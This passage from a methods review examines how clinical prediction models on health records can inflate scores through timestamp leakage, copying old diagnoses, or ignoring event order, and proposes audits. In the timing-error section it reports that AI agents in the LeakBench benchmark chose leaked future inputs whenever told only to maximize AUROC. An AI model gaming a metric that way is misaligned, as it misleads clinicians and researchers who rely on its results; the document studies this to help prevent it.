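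Coding habits also differ between hospitals. Platelet counts fell below the normal range in 18.0% of stays in Toronto and 15.6% at Stanford's children's hospital, but the matching diagnosis code appeared in 0.3% and 8.7%. An abnormal result doesn't always warrant a diagnosis, so these figures overstate the number of true omissions. They do show that the recorded date of onset can depend on a hospital's coding habits. If each affected stay had a one-in-five chance of being coded, the code would first appear at the fifth affected stay on average. A model that predicts the code from the four earlier stays may only be recognizing a disease already visible in their laboratory results.

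### How much a timing error matters

Two audits from 2026 reached very different results. In one, Lyu and colleagues found that 10.15% of the clinical notes in their data were timestamped before they were created. Their models receive each note's type but not its text. To measure the effect, they moved every note to the time when its first version was filed and reran their tabular baseline, a conventional model that works from summaries of the record. Its mean AUROC over 44 tasks fell from 0.8444 to 0.8434, a change no larger than the difference between two fits of the same model. Over all 47 tasks, 24 scores fell, 21 rose and two stayed the same. Lyu and colleagues therefore kept the original times.

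The result is reassuring about those notes, but Lyu and colleagues did not retrain the transformer for this check. They had already moved the diagnosis codes to discharge, so the check did not test for the leak that Ramadan and colleagues describe. The effect was also likely to be small, because a misdated note matters only if its timestamp falls before the prediction and its true time falls after it.

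Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *LeakBench*, which tests whether AI agents that build clinical models choose inputs from after the prediction time. In its best-known comparison, a mortality model's AUPRC rises from 0.242 to 0.444 when the model gets the leaked inputs. Those figures come from an earlier manuscript that five of the same researchers had submitted for publication. Bao and colleagues used them to set the strength of the leak in LeakBench's artificial data, so a similar gain on that data is built in and doesn't confirm the original finding.

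LeakBench's results on real records are better evidence. Bao and colleagues predicted death in hospital for 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions, using information up to 24 hours after arrival. They compared a model that also had late laboratory results, length of stay and procedures with the same model refitted without them. The leaked inputs raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. These inputs did not include diagnosis codes, so the comparison shows how serious a timing error can be but does not measure the effect of the one in Ramadan and colleagues' study.

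Bao and colleagues included diagnoses in their comparison on 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, counting secondary diagnoses as leaked unless they had a present-on-admission flag. A model built by a small language model scored an AUPRC of 0.28 with the leaked inputs and 0.14 without them. The leaked inputs also included length of stay and procedures, so the share of the difference due to diagnoses is unknown. The score without leaked inputs may also be slightly too high because of what the flag means.

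When deaths are rare, a leaked code can raise average precision, an estimate of AUPRC, much more than AUROC. For example, among 1,000 patients, 20 of whom die, a model might place one death at every fifth position in its top 100. On average, 42 of the 980 survivors would rank above each death, giving an AUROC of 0.96 and an average precision of 0.20. If a leaked code moved all 20 deaths to the top, both scores would rise to 1, a gain of 0.04 for AUROC and 0.80 for average precision. Lyu and colleagues reported only AUROC for their note check, so they could have missed a modest effect on AUPRC.

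The share of misdated entries is a poor guide to how much they affect the results. A tenth of the notes had the wrong time with no visible effect on AUROC, but a rare code such as brain death can almost determine a prediction by itself.

### The audit, in order

Most kinds of entry have at least two relevant times. The table draws on the advice of Albu and colleagues and the choices Lyu and colleagues tested.

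| Entry | When it describes the patient | When a model may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | When the nurse took the sample | When the laboratory released the result, which for a positive culture is often more than a day later |
| Clinical note | When the clinician saw the patient | When the first version was filed |
| Drug order with a date but no time | At an unknown hour that day | At the end of the day |
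| Diagnosis code without a time | Unknown | After discharge, once coding is complete |
| Procedure code entered for billing | At the time of the procedure | When it entered the system, often after discharge |

1. Establish the event time for each kind of entry, meaning the moment it describes the patient. Use this time to date outcomes. A kidney injury, for instance, belongs to the time of the blood sample that revealed it.

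2. Find the entry time, when the record system first stored the information. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using only this time for inputs. Ask the hospital's data engineers whether the exported timestamp marks creation or the last change, because many systems overwrite the first with the second. Then tabulate the delay between event and entry separately for notes, tests, drugs and diagnoses.

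3. Fix the prediction time, and check that every input existed by then. Bao and colleagues give each input *j* an availability of 1 if its time is no later than the prediction time and 0 otherwise. A derived input gets the lowest availability among its sources, so a risk score that includes length of stay fails, and so does any input of unknown origin. Searching for suspicious names is no substitute. A list of forbidden names caught the leak in all ten of their test runs, but in none after they renamed the columns. The same check applies to the choice of patients, since selecting heart patients by discharge code also uses the future. Anyone who leaves the work to an AI agent should state the prediction time explicitly. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each chose leaked inputs in ten out of ten runs when told only to maximize AUROC, and in none when told to predict at admission.

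4. Count the ties. Work out what share of neighbouring events have the same timestamp and which rule decides their order. If the rule is a coder's ranking, discard it for any prediction made during the stay. Shuffling tied events, or using an encoding that ignores their order, can then show whether the rule mattered.

5. Rerun the model with corrected times. Keep the patients, the data split and the settings the same, and correct one kind of entry at a time so that the cause of any change is clear. Report AUPRC as well as AUROC, and compare the change with the variation between repeated fits. It also helps to vary the cut-off, as *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) does by scoring mortality prediction at 24 hours, at 48 hours and on the full stay. Correct timestamps alone would not remove the comfort-care orders near the end of a stay, which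 give away the outcome because the doctors already expect it.

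## Testing whether a model predicts new disease or repeats the record

Even with correct dates, a trained model can score well by repeating old diagnoses. Five tests help to detect this, and it makes sense to run the cheapest first:

1. Score a rule that copies the last visit.
2. Report new and recurring codes separately.
3. Drop cases whose history already contains the target disease.
4. Compare the model with baselines that use only age, sex and visit counts.
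5. Delete earlier copies of a code and see how the prediction moves.

### Scoring a rule that copies

For the invented patient, the copying rule gives these results:

| Forecast | Precision | Recall | New conditions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 copied to predict visit 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 of 1 |
| Visit 2 copied to predict visit 3 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0 of 1 |
| Both together | 5/6 | 5/7 | 0 of 2 |

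A model with the same precision and recall may have learned nothing more than the rule.

Measures such as AUROC require a ranking of all codes, so the rule must also rank the codes that were not in the last visit. A sensible version puts the last visit's codes first, then older codes from the patient's record, then all other codes by how common they are in the training data. It will find some new conditions by luck, because common diseases such as hypertension are often the next to appear. This makes it a harder baseline to beat, and its score should appear beside the model's in any table of next-visit results.

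Published comparisons often leave out a copying rule, though Qu and Färber's comparison on eICU includes one. The studies of Chet and EviCare, described below, compared their models with eight and nine others, respectively, but none was a copying rule. Their overall scores are hard to interpret because the studies don't report how much of each score copying alone would have achieved.

### Separating new codes from recurring ones

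The second test computes each score twice, once for recurring codes and once for new ones. Li and colleagues scored BEHRT on first incidences in 2020, and Lu, Han and Ning (2021) split the results for their model, Chet, in this way in *Context-aware Health Event Prediction via Transition Functions on Dynamic Disease Graphs*. Both predate Foresight, the model that Rajamohan and colleagues credit with first showing that performance drops on new concepts.

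Chet is a graph network, not a transformer, that predicts the diagnoses at a patient's last visit from those at earlier visits. Lu and colleagues called a diagnosis persistent if it was also present at the previous visit and emerging if it was not. On MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, Chet's top 20 predictions included 37.9% of the diagnoses, compared with 36.7% for the best earlier model. Scoring the two groups separately showed that most of Chet's advantage over the other models came from emerging diagnoses.

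In this split, an emerging disease only has to be absent from the previous visit, so one that was coded at visit 1, left out at visit 2 and coded again at visit 3 counts as emerging. For diabetes, this pattern would mean the code was missed at visit 2, but for pneumonia it could mean a new infection, which a doctor would want to predict. It is best to decide for each disease whether a return counts as new.

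Lu and colleagues divided the recalls for persistent and emerging diseases by the total number of diagnoses at the visit, so the two add up to the overall recall. At the invented patient's visit 3, a perfect model would score 0.75 on persistent diseases and 0.25 on emerging ones. Dividing the emerging recall by the number of emerging diseases would give that model a score of 1 on them, which is easier to read.

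*Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, preprint 2022, journal article 2024) has the largest of these splits by number of patients, apart from BEHRT's. The model is a GPT-style transformer that predicts the next medical concept in a patient's timeline. The concepts include disorders, drugs, findings and procedures, and a separate program extracts them from doctors' notes. The data covered 811,336 patients from King's College Hospital in London, the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, and MIMIC-III.

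Kraljevic and colleagues counted a concept as recurring if it had appeared anywhere earlier in the timeline. The table gives results for the model's single best guess, which counted as correct if the predicted concept appeared within 30 days.

| Data | New concepts (precision / recall) | Recurring concepts (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|
| King's College Hospital | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.83 / 0.77 |
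| South London and Maudsley | 0.38 / 0.23 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.52 / 0.32 | 0.83 / 0.67 |

The gap between new and recurring concepts shrinks when the model gets ten guesses and only one has to be right. Precision at King's then rises to 0.80 for new concepts and 1.00 for recurring ones. Reporting only these figures would make the model look much better at predicting new disease.

The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure how much the model copies. Before scoring, Kraljevic and colleagues removed all old concepts from the output if the true next concept was new, and all new concepts if it was recurring. For a recurring concept, the model therefore chooses only among concepts already in the patient's timeline, which held at most 256 entries. For a new concept, it chooses among thousands, since the King's data contained 10,512 distinct concepts, so even random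 guessing would do better on recurring concepts.

The split also depends on a filter described in the preprint. To reduce errors from the extraction program, Kraljevic and colleagues kept a concept only if it appeared at least twice in the patient's timeline. The same filter would delete the invented patient's pneumonia and kidney disease, which each appear once, and leave visit 3 with no new condition. It also uses future information, because a first mention stays in the timeline only if a later one follows. The filter may be a reasonable way to clean noisy text, but it removes some of the new conditions that the test is meant to count.

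### When the best overall model is among the worst on new disease

*EviCare* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that an overall score can mislead. The researchers gave language models a patient's diagnoses as text and asked them to predict the diagnoses at the next visit, grouped into 285 broad categories for MIMIC-III. Their own system, also called EviCare, combines a language model with a network trained on health records. The network supplies a list of likely diagnoses and evidence for them. A novel diagnosis counted as correct only if it appeared at the next visit and at none of the patient's previous visits, which is a stricter rule than the one for Chet.

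The table shows precision among the top ten predictions, in percent, on MIMIC-III. The trained networks used only 5% of the training data.

| Model | Type | All diagnoses | Novel diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 47.0 | 2.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Language model | 41.2 | 2.2 |
| BoxLM | Trained network | 45.4 | 16.5 |
| RETAIN | Trained network | 38.7 | 16.4 |
| StageNet | Trained network | 35.7 | 20.4 |
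| EviCare with BoxLM | Combination | 51.7 | 24.4 |

Among the nine models that Zhang and colleagues compared with EviCare, Qwen3-8B had the highest overall precision but the second-lowest precision on novel diagnoses. StageNet ranked second from last overall but tied for first on novel diagnoses, so choosing between the two by overall precision would select the worse model for early detection. The pattern was similar on MIMIC-IV, where Qwen3-8B scored 50.4 overall and 6.4 on novel diagnoses, while RETAIN scored 43.2 overall and 14.0 on novel diagnoses.

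Both language models are small and dated, so the result may not apply to current ones. The inputs may also have differed between the two columns. The paper's problem statement gives both tasks the same patient history, but its prompt for novel diagnoses includes only the latest visit. Missing history could therefore explain some of the drop for language models.

Much like Foresight's filter, EviCare's prompt for the novel task lists only candidate diagnoses that are absent from the patient's record. Adding this list to Qwen3-8B, without EviCare's other components, raised its precision on novel diagnoses from 2.8 to 12.1. The gain came both from removing old diagnoses and from using a trained network to choose the candidates, so it does not show how much of the low precision was due to repetition.

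Removing old codes from a model's output before scoring can change whether it appears to predict new disease. Suppose that for the invented patient's visit 3, a model ranks heart failure first, followed by diabetes, hypertension and kidney disease. The first three are already in the record, so the model's top three predictions include no new disease. Once the recorded codes are removed, kidney disease moves to the top and the model is scored as finding it. The original ranking is still sensible, because the old conditions are more likely to appear at the next visit.

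The filtered score measures how well the model predicts which new disease is coming, while the unfiltered score reflects what a doctor would see in a list of the model's top predictions. Both are worth reporting because a large difference between them means the model has useful information about new disease but ranks old diagnoses above new ones. In live use, a clinic could also remove every code already in the record, but it could not use Foresight's version, which depends on knowing whether the next concept will be new.

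### Dropping patients who already have the disease

A third approach is to pick one disease and test only on patients who do not have it yet. Gao and colleagues did this for RAVEN on the NYU Langone records, with 70% of the patients for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The test covered seven conditions: dementia, knee osteoarthritis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), heart failure, heart attack, pancreatic cancer and prostate cancer. They built the test cases as follows:

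1. Choose a prediction date and give the model the patient's visits from the 365 days before it.
2. Drop the case if the history already contains any code for the target disease.
3. Drop the case if the first such code appears within a year after the prediction date.
4. Count the case as positive if the first code appears after that year but within the horizon, which is two or five years.
5. Move the prediction date forward along the record and repeat.

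As with EHRSHOT's diagnosis tasks, copying an old code can't produce a correct answer here, so this test needs no copying baseline.

One patient can contribute several cases. The two-year heart failure test had 263,220 cases from 81,259 patients. Of these cases, 2,874 were positive, and they came from 1,989 patients. Cases from the same patient resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Gao and colleagues therefore computed their confidence intervals by resampling patients rather than individual cases.

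Because of the one-year gap, a two-year forecast covers only disease that first appears in the second year. The gap removes many cases that doctors were already investigating at the time of prediction, but it cannot correct a misdated code. It also makes the test population somewhat artificial, because a clinic can't tell in advance which patients will fall ill within a year and exclude them. Reporting results with and without the gap would show how much of the performance depends on these first-year cases.

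The choice of codes matters as much as the choice of dates. Gao and colleagues defined heart failure by 26 diagnosis codes, so a switch from one heart failure code to another does not count as a new disease. Their definition of dementia also included drugs such as donepezil, which helps exclude patients who are already being treated but have no diagnosis code.

Some of the other code choices are less convincing. The prostate cancer set includes the code for a personal history of prostate cancer. Excluding patients who already have this code makes sense, but using it as an outcome means that a man treated years ago at another hospital can count as a new case when a doctor notes his history. The COPD set includes bronchitis not specified as acute or chronic, and the dementia set includes mild cognitive impairment. A safer design uses a broad set of codes to exclude patients and a narrower one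 to define the outcome.

Excluding patients who already have the disease works only if their records show it. A patient who has had heart failure since 2010 but first came to NYU Langone in 2015 would have no earlier code there and could look like a new case. Requiring a year or two of recorded visits without the disease would reduce this error but shrink the test set. The search for earlier codes should also cover the patient's whole record, not just the 365 days that the model receives.

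### Comparing with age, sex and visit counts

A model can pass all three tests without learning much from the patient's history, because old people get more diseases than young ones and people who visit often collect more codes. Gao and colleagues checked for this with two simple baselines, logistic regression and gradient boosting. They trained a separate model of each kind for every disease and horizon, using age, sex, race and ethnicity, the number of codes of each type, and the number of visits and codes in total and over the last 30, 90 and 180 days. The inputs did not include which diseases the patient had.

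The tests also included only people at realistic risk: men for prostate cancer, people aged 65 or over for dementia, those aged 45 or over for heart failure and knee osteoarthritis, and those aged 40 or over for COPD and heart attack. Pancreatic cancer was left out because it had too few cases. RAVEN had the highest AUROC in all 12 comparisons (six diseases at two horizons). For heart failure within two years, its AUROC was 0.810, against 0.739 for the better baseline.

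RAVEN's AUROC for the same task was 0.857 over all ages, so part of that score came from ranking older people above younger ones. The table shows this effect more clearly by comparing RAVEN's two-year AUROC over everyone with its AUROC among men aged 60 to 70.

| Disease | RAVEN, everyone | RAVEN, men 60–70 | Better baseline, men 60–70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.910 | 0.592 | 0.542 |
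| Heart failure | 0.857 | 0.721 | 0.620 |
| Heart attack | 0.793 | 0.666 | 0.632 |
| Dementia | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.633 |
| Knee osteoarthritis | 0.726 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| COPD | 0.691 | 0.643 | 0.604 |

Prostate cancer goes from the best result to the worst. Most of its 0.910 comes from the patients being men and mostly past middle age, which a doctor knows without a model. Heart failure holds up best, and it is the only disease in this group for which the 95% intervals of RAVEN and the better baseline do not overlap. RAVEN beat the better baseline in 73 of the 88 groups defined by disease, horizon, age and sex, including all 16 for heart failure.

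These results are good evidence that RAVEN uses more than age, sex and the number of visits. They don't show that it has learned how illness develops over time, because the baselines didn't include past diagnoses. A stronger test would be a logistic regression that also includes whether each earlier code is present, but not when or how often it was recorded. If that matched RAVEN, the gain over the baselines would come from familiar risk factors such as hypertension rather than from how the patient's illness developed.

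### Deleting earlier copies of a code

The tests so far compare scores, which is only indirect evidence of what the model relies on. A direct test is to delete earlier copies of a code and run the model again.

It helps to do this in two stages, first deleting only the duplicates and then every copy. The following model probabilities for the invented patient's visit 3 are made up to show how to read the result.

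| Diabetes codes left in the input | Diabetes at visit 3 | Kidney disease at visit 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Visit 2 only | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The model relies heavily on the old diabetes code to predict diabetes, and this kind of copying inflates next-visit scores. It also uses the code to predict kidney disease, but diabetes is a real risk factor for kidney disease. Deleting the duplicate code barely changes either prediction. If deleting it had cut the predicted kidney risk to 0.05, the model would have been responding to the repetition itself, perhaps because patients with many repeated codes tend to be sicker. Such a model could predict poorly at a hospital where billing rules require fewer repeats.

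Log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are better than raw probabilities for comparing common and rare diseases. Deleting both diabetes codes lowers the log odds by 3.0 for diabetes and by 1.0 for kidney disease.

Several precautions make the result easier to trust:

- Keep the visit and its date even if the deletion leaves it empty. Otherwise the number and spacing of visits change too.
- As a control, delete the same number of other diagnosis codes from the same visits. Any deletion shortens the record, and that alone can move a prediction.
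- Repeat the test after also deleting related drugs and laboratory results. A patient who takes metformin almost certainly has diabetes, so the model may not need the diagnosis code, and a small change after deleting that code alone doesn't prove that the model ignores the disease.
- Run the test on many patients and report the spread as well as the average.

Real records often lack codes for diseases that the patient has, so deleting a code can still leave a realistic record. Deleting a whole group of related entries is more likely to create a record unlike any in the training data, and the model's predictions may then change because the input is unusual.

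Foresight's web application includes a tool that uses gradients to estimate how much each earlier concept contributed to a forecast, which takes less computation than deleting codes and rerunning the model. The estimates can help researchers choose which codes to delete, but deletion is still necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, and removing a code is a large change.

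### The on-time ratio and its weaknesses

Rajamohan and colleagues proposed a measure to detect repetition, the on-time rate, which Gao and colleagues later renamed the on-time ratio. Among the patients who develop a disease and whom the model flags at any visit, before or after diagnosis, it is the share first flagged at or before the first recorded onset. A model that only repeats diagnoses flags patients after that onset, so it should score zero.

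The two papers are not fully consistent about the denominator. Rajamohan and colleagues divide by the number of patients the model correctly flagged, and the results section of the RAVEN paper describes the same calculation. But the formula in the RAVEN paper's methods section divides by the number of all patients who developed the disease, flagged or not. The choice makes a large difference, as the following invented models show. For each model, 100 patients develop the disease.

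| Model | Flagged at any time | Flagged on time | On time / flagged | On time / all who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| B | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Flags everyone at every visit | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Model B's ratio is twice model A's, but B detects only five more patients early. Most of the difference comes from late flags, since B makes 25 and A makes 60. Model C detects no more patients early than A does, but its ratio is still twice A's because it makes fewer late flags. A higher ratio is therefore not enough to show that a method that discourages a model from repeating codes, such as the loss used to train RAVEN, improves early detection.

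Dividing by all the patients who fell ill fixes that problem, but neither version counts false alarms, so a model that flags everyone gets a perfect score. Even random flags do well when patients have many visits. Suppose a model flags 5% of visits at random, and each patient who falls ill has 20 predictions up to the onset and 20 after it. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, by the onset and 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, overall. The on-time ratio is therefore 0.74, higher than for models A, B and C, although the flags contain no information. The same model would flag 87% of healthy patients with 40 visits at least once.

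The ratio also depends on how one dates a prediction. The date should be that of the visit being predicted, not the visit at which the prediction is made. For example, if heart failure is first recorded at visit 2, the copying rule predicts it again for visit 3. This prediction counts as late if it is dated to visit 3, but dating it to visit 2 would make it count as on time and give pure copying a perfect ratio. A quick way to check the dating is to run the copying rule through the evaluation code and confirm that it scores zero.

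The threshold for flagging a disease can also distort the comparison. Gao and colleagues chose each disease's threshold by maximizing the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the validation patients. If the validation cases include recurring codes, the chosen threshold may suit repeated diagnoses, which are easy to predict with high confidence, but be too high for new ones. Two models' ratios can then differ because of their thresholds rather than what they learned.

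An on-time ratio is informative only alongside these figures:

- the number of patients who fell ill, the number flagged at any time and the number flagged on time;
- the number of patients flagged who never developed the disease, with models compared at the same rate of false alarms;
- how far ahead the flags came, for example the share of patients flagged at least 90 days and at least a year before the onset, since a flag raised the day before counts the same as one raised years earlier;
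- the threshold, and whether recurring codes were among the data used to set it;
- the ratio that random flags would achieve on the same patients at the same flagging rate.

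## Testing whether a model uses the order of events

Deleting codes shows how much a model depends on the contents of a record. To test whether it also depends on the order of the codes, one can keep every code and change only the sequence or the dates. Four tests do this, and they support different conclusions.

| Test | What changes | What a lower score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle codes within visits | The listing order inside each visit | The model uses an order that is usually arbitrary |
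| Shuffle whole visits | Which set of codes comes first, second and so on | The model relies on the order of visits |
| Randomise or remove times | The gaps between visits, while their order stays | The model uses the spacing of visits |
| Retrain on shuffled visits | The order in both the training and the test data | The order held information that the model could use for this task |

Suppose a model predicts the invented patient's visit 3, and we swap the codes of visits 1 and 2. Diabetes and hypertension appear at both visits, so the swap moves only pneumonia and heart failure. If most codes recur at every visit, no shuffle changes the record much, and a small drop in the score is weak evidence of whether the model uses order. It helps to report how many codes changed visits. Short records cause a similar problem, because a random shuffle of two visits leaves them in the original order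 half the time.

### What to hold fixed

The easiest mistake in a shuffling test is to move the dates along with the codes. Many transformers take each token's position from the date of its visit, so moving both gives the model the same dated events in a different listing order. A BERT-style model ignores the listing order, so its prediction stays the same regardless of what it has learned about time. The test should therefore keep the dates and the patient's age in place and move only the sets of codes from one date to another.

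When events are shuffled, each test result should stay with its test. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, turned records into text for a language model. When they swapped the names of events of the same type within each patient's record, AUROC for death in intensive care fell from 0.887 to 0.791. Swapping names resembles shuffling events, but it also puts one test's name on another test's value, so the drop can't be attributed to order.

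A model that copies the latest codes will change its prediction when a different visit comes last, even if it doesn't use the order of the other visits. Running the test once with the last visit fixed and once with it free to move separates the effect of changing the last visit from the effect of reordering the earlier ones.

The shuffled and intact records should also come from the same patients. *FlatASCEND* (2026) describes a shuffling test on 200 patients and a main analysis of 500, and notes that the effect sizes would differ partly for that reason.

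### Reliance and useful information

Shuffling events only at test time leaves the trained model unchanged, so it measures how much that model relies on their order. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (2026), for example, reports that a model of kidney transplant patients performed worse when its developers shuffled the timing of the samples during evaluation. This is good evidence that the model used the timing, but it doesn't show that the timing was necessary, because the score can also fall when shuffled records look unlike anything in the training data.

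Retraining removes that second cause by letting the model learn whatever the unordered codes have to offer. Three scores are enough to separate the two questions:

- *A*: trained and tested on ordered records
- *B*: trained on ordered records, tested on shuffled ones
- *C*: trained and tested on shuffled records

*A* − *B* measures how much the model relies on order, and *A* − *C* measures how much useful information the order gives this kind of model. If *B* is low but *C* is close to *A*, the model relied on the order but could have learned to perform about as well without it. A pretrained model must be both pretrained and fine-tuned on shuffled records, because otherwise it will already have learned from the order.

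*MambaTG* (2026), a non-medical paper on predicting links in changing networks, shuffled each history once before training and kept that order throughout. This is a useful precaution because reshuffling in every round of training would act as data augmentation, which can raise the score and hide the effect of losing the order. Augmentation is acceptable if the aim is to find the best model without order, but then the ordered model needs equally careful tuning.

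### Shuffling codes within visits

The best-known test of order within visits comes from Rupp, Peter and Pattipaka (2023), whose *ExBEHRT* extended BEHRT with procedures, laboratory tests and other data from US hospitals. They took 50 random test patients, shuffled the diagnoses, procedures and laboratory tests within each visit 50 times, and recorded the predicted label each time. Their measure, label purity, is the share of a patient's 50 predictions that matched the most common one, averaged over patients.

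| Task | Label purity | Patients with the outcome | AUROC without shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 6 months of a first cancer diagnosis | 0.982 | 31.7% | 0.715 |
| Death within 12 months of a first cancer diagnosis | 0.988 | 38.5% | 0.743 |
| Readmission within 30 days after heart failure | 0.991 | 28.2% | 0.567 |

For death within six months, about 45 of the 2,500 runs produced a different label from the patient's usual one. Rupp and colleagues conclude that the model is very robust to changes in order within visits.

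Label purity is a weak measure, though, because a model that gives everyone the same label scores a perfect 1. The highest purity came from the readmission task, where the model ranked patients only slightly better than guessing. Purity also misses any change in predicted risk that doesn't cross the cut-off. If an outcome affects 2% of patients, a shuffle could raise one patient's predicted risk from 0.02 to 0.20, moving them far up a list ranked by risk, without changing their label at a cut-off of 0.5. The outcomes in this study were not rare, so the problem was probably milder, but the comparison should still have included the predicted probabilities. The average change in log odds per patient would show how much the predictions moved, and AUROC and AUPRC would show whether the model ranked patients less accurately after the shuffle.

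ExBEHRT's design also limits what the shuffle could change. Like BEHRT, it does not use the order of diagnoses within a visit. It adds the vectors for procedures and laboratory tests to those of the diagnoses in the same slot, so the shuffle changed which items it added together. The result therefore shows that these pairings rarely affected the label. It does not show how shuffling would affect a next-token model, which processes the codes of a visit one after another.

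### Shuffling, random times and retraining in EBES

*EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024) applies three of the four tests to ten datasets of time-stamped events. Two of them, PhysioNet 2012 and MIMIC-III, are medical, and the task in both is to predict death from repeated measurements. The table gives the change in AUROC as a percentage of the original score. The GRU is an older kind of network that reads events one at a time, and mTAND and PrimeNet are models designed for irregular timing.

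| Experiment | Model | PhysioNet 2012 | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events shuffled at test time | Transformer | +0.03% | −0.00% |
| | GRU | −1.49% | −4.24% |
| | mTAND | −4.13% | −5.05% |
| | PrimeNet | −3.95% | −3.72% |
| Random times at test time | mTAND | −0.08% | −0.23% |
| | PrimeNet | +0.09% | −0.40% |
| Retrained without times, order kept | GRU | −0.00% | −0.27% |
| Retrained without times, order shuffled | GRU | −0.22% | −1.25% |

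Osin and colleagues tested the transformer only in the first experiment, where it seems not to have used the order of events at all. However, they gave each event its time as a feature before shuffling, so the time moved with the event. They also let an automatic search decide whether the transformer should encode position, and shuffling had no effect where the search left position out.

Results on their artificial Pendulum dataset show that a model can use timing even if shuffling the events doesn't change its accuracy. The researchers designed the dataset so that timing matters, and gave it ten equally common classes. The transformer classified 65.8% of cases correctly, against 18.6% for a simple network that sees only a summary of all the events. The transformer must have used the timing, yet shuffling changed its accuracy by 0.00%, presumably because it could still read the times attached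 to the events. Its results on the medical data therefore don't show that it was only counting events.

On MIMIC-III, shuffling events at test time lowered the GRU's AUROC by 4.24% (about 0.038). Retraining on shuffled data without times lowered it by only 1.25% (about 0.011), and some of that drop came from losing the times. Most of the test-time drop therefore occurred because the original model relied on the order, even though a GRU trained without it performs nearly as well. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments treated times differently.

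On PhysioNet 2012, order seems to matter very little. The simple summary network scored an AUROC of 0.835 there, close to the transformer's 0.838.

The random-time test replaced the real times with random ones in ascending order, which keeps the sequence of events but destroys the spacing. mTAND and PrimeNet lost at most 0.40% on the medical data, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% from shuffling. Both models seem to have used the sequence but hardly the gaps between events.

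### A test on British general practice records

Intensive care measurements differ greatly from years of coded visits. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) provide a test on data closer to coded visits. They used CPRD, a large database of UK general practice records, to predict emergency hospital admission within a year for people aged 65 or over.

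Their model, TG-CNN, represents a patient's history as a graph, with events as nodes and elapsed times on the connections, and gives older events less weight. It is not a transformer. The researchers trained it on 570,125 patients, then shuffled the events of 63,347 test patients 50 times without retraining. AUROC, AUPRC and precision fell, and the Brier score and calibration got worse. The researchers plot the sizes of these changes but don't state them in the text.

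The model clearly relied on order, but it wasn't the best model. Without any shuffling, TG-CNN had an AUROC of 0.702 on the test patients, compared with 0.710 for a random forest and 0.733 for LASSO, a logistic regression that drops uninformative inputs. The latter two models received only the patient's demographics and whether each code was present, not when it was recorded. LASSO's lead over TG-CNN is less secure than these figures suggest, since TG-CNN was slightly ahead in cross-validation (0.712 against 0.705). The random forest beat TG-CNN in cross-validation too.

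Aslam and colleagues suggest that a patient's accumulated conditions and drugs matter more for this outcome than their order. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain TG-CNN on shuffled records, so we can't tell from the study whether the task doesn't require order or the model uses it badly.

Recall rose when the researchers shuffled the events. They suggest that British doctors often code a stable condition only once, so TG-CNN gives too little weight to an important early diagnosis until a shuffle moves it later. A simpler explanation is that shuffling raised the predicted risks overall. More patients would then cross the cut-off, which increases recall and usually lowers precision. Comparing the average predicted risk before and after shuffling would help decide between the two explanations.

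### Transformers trained without times

Recent experiments on transformers have mostly removed the times of events and kept their order. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (*Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, 2025) trained transformers on MIMIC-IV with and without time features, with ten runs of each. Gupta and colleagues removed phrases giving the time between events from their text version of MIMIC-IV and averaged the results over three runs.

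| Study | Task | AUROC with times | AUROC without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Attrach and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.823 | 0.820 |
| | Death in intensive care | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| | Death within a year of discharge | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| | Readmission within 30 days | 0.699 | 0.698 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Death in intensive care | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| | Readmission to intensive care | 0.794 | 0.794 |
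| | Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| | Readmission within 30 days | 0.775 | 0.772 |

Al Attrach and colleagues found no statistically significant differences. AUPRC changed more in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, falling from 0.556 to 0.540 for hospital readmission and rising from 0.333 to 0.346 for death in hospital.

Lee, Solo and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Before Training* that removing time tokens could help slightly. They trained next-token models on MIMIC-IV hospital stays and used the first 24 hours to predict outcomes over the following day. Models given only the order of events did better on average in all eight groups of outcomes, and the improvement was significant in five, but AUROC rose by no more than 0.009. The gain may come from shorter inputs, since removing the time tokens cut the median input length from 93 tokens to 83.

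These results agree with the small effects that Guo and colleagues found at a children's hospital, where age-based positions had a slight advantage. That advantage was no longer significant when they applied the pretrained models to adults in MIMIC-IV.

All four studies kept the order of events, so they show only that exact times add little beyond that order. Their tasks mostly concern a single hospital stay or the weeks after it, and the spacing of visits could matter more for a disease that develops over ten years.

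### Reading the results

| Result | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling within visits changes nothing | The model ignores an arbitrary order, as it should | Confirm this with predicted probabilities as well as labels |
| Shuffling within visits changes the predictions | The model uses the listing rule or the billing rank | Change the encoding, or randomise the order before training |
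| Shuffling visits changes nothing | The model is counting codes, or the task needs no more | Check that the dates stayed in place, then compare with a model that sees only code counts |
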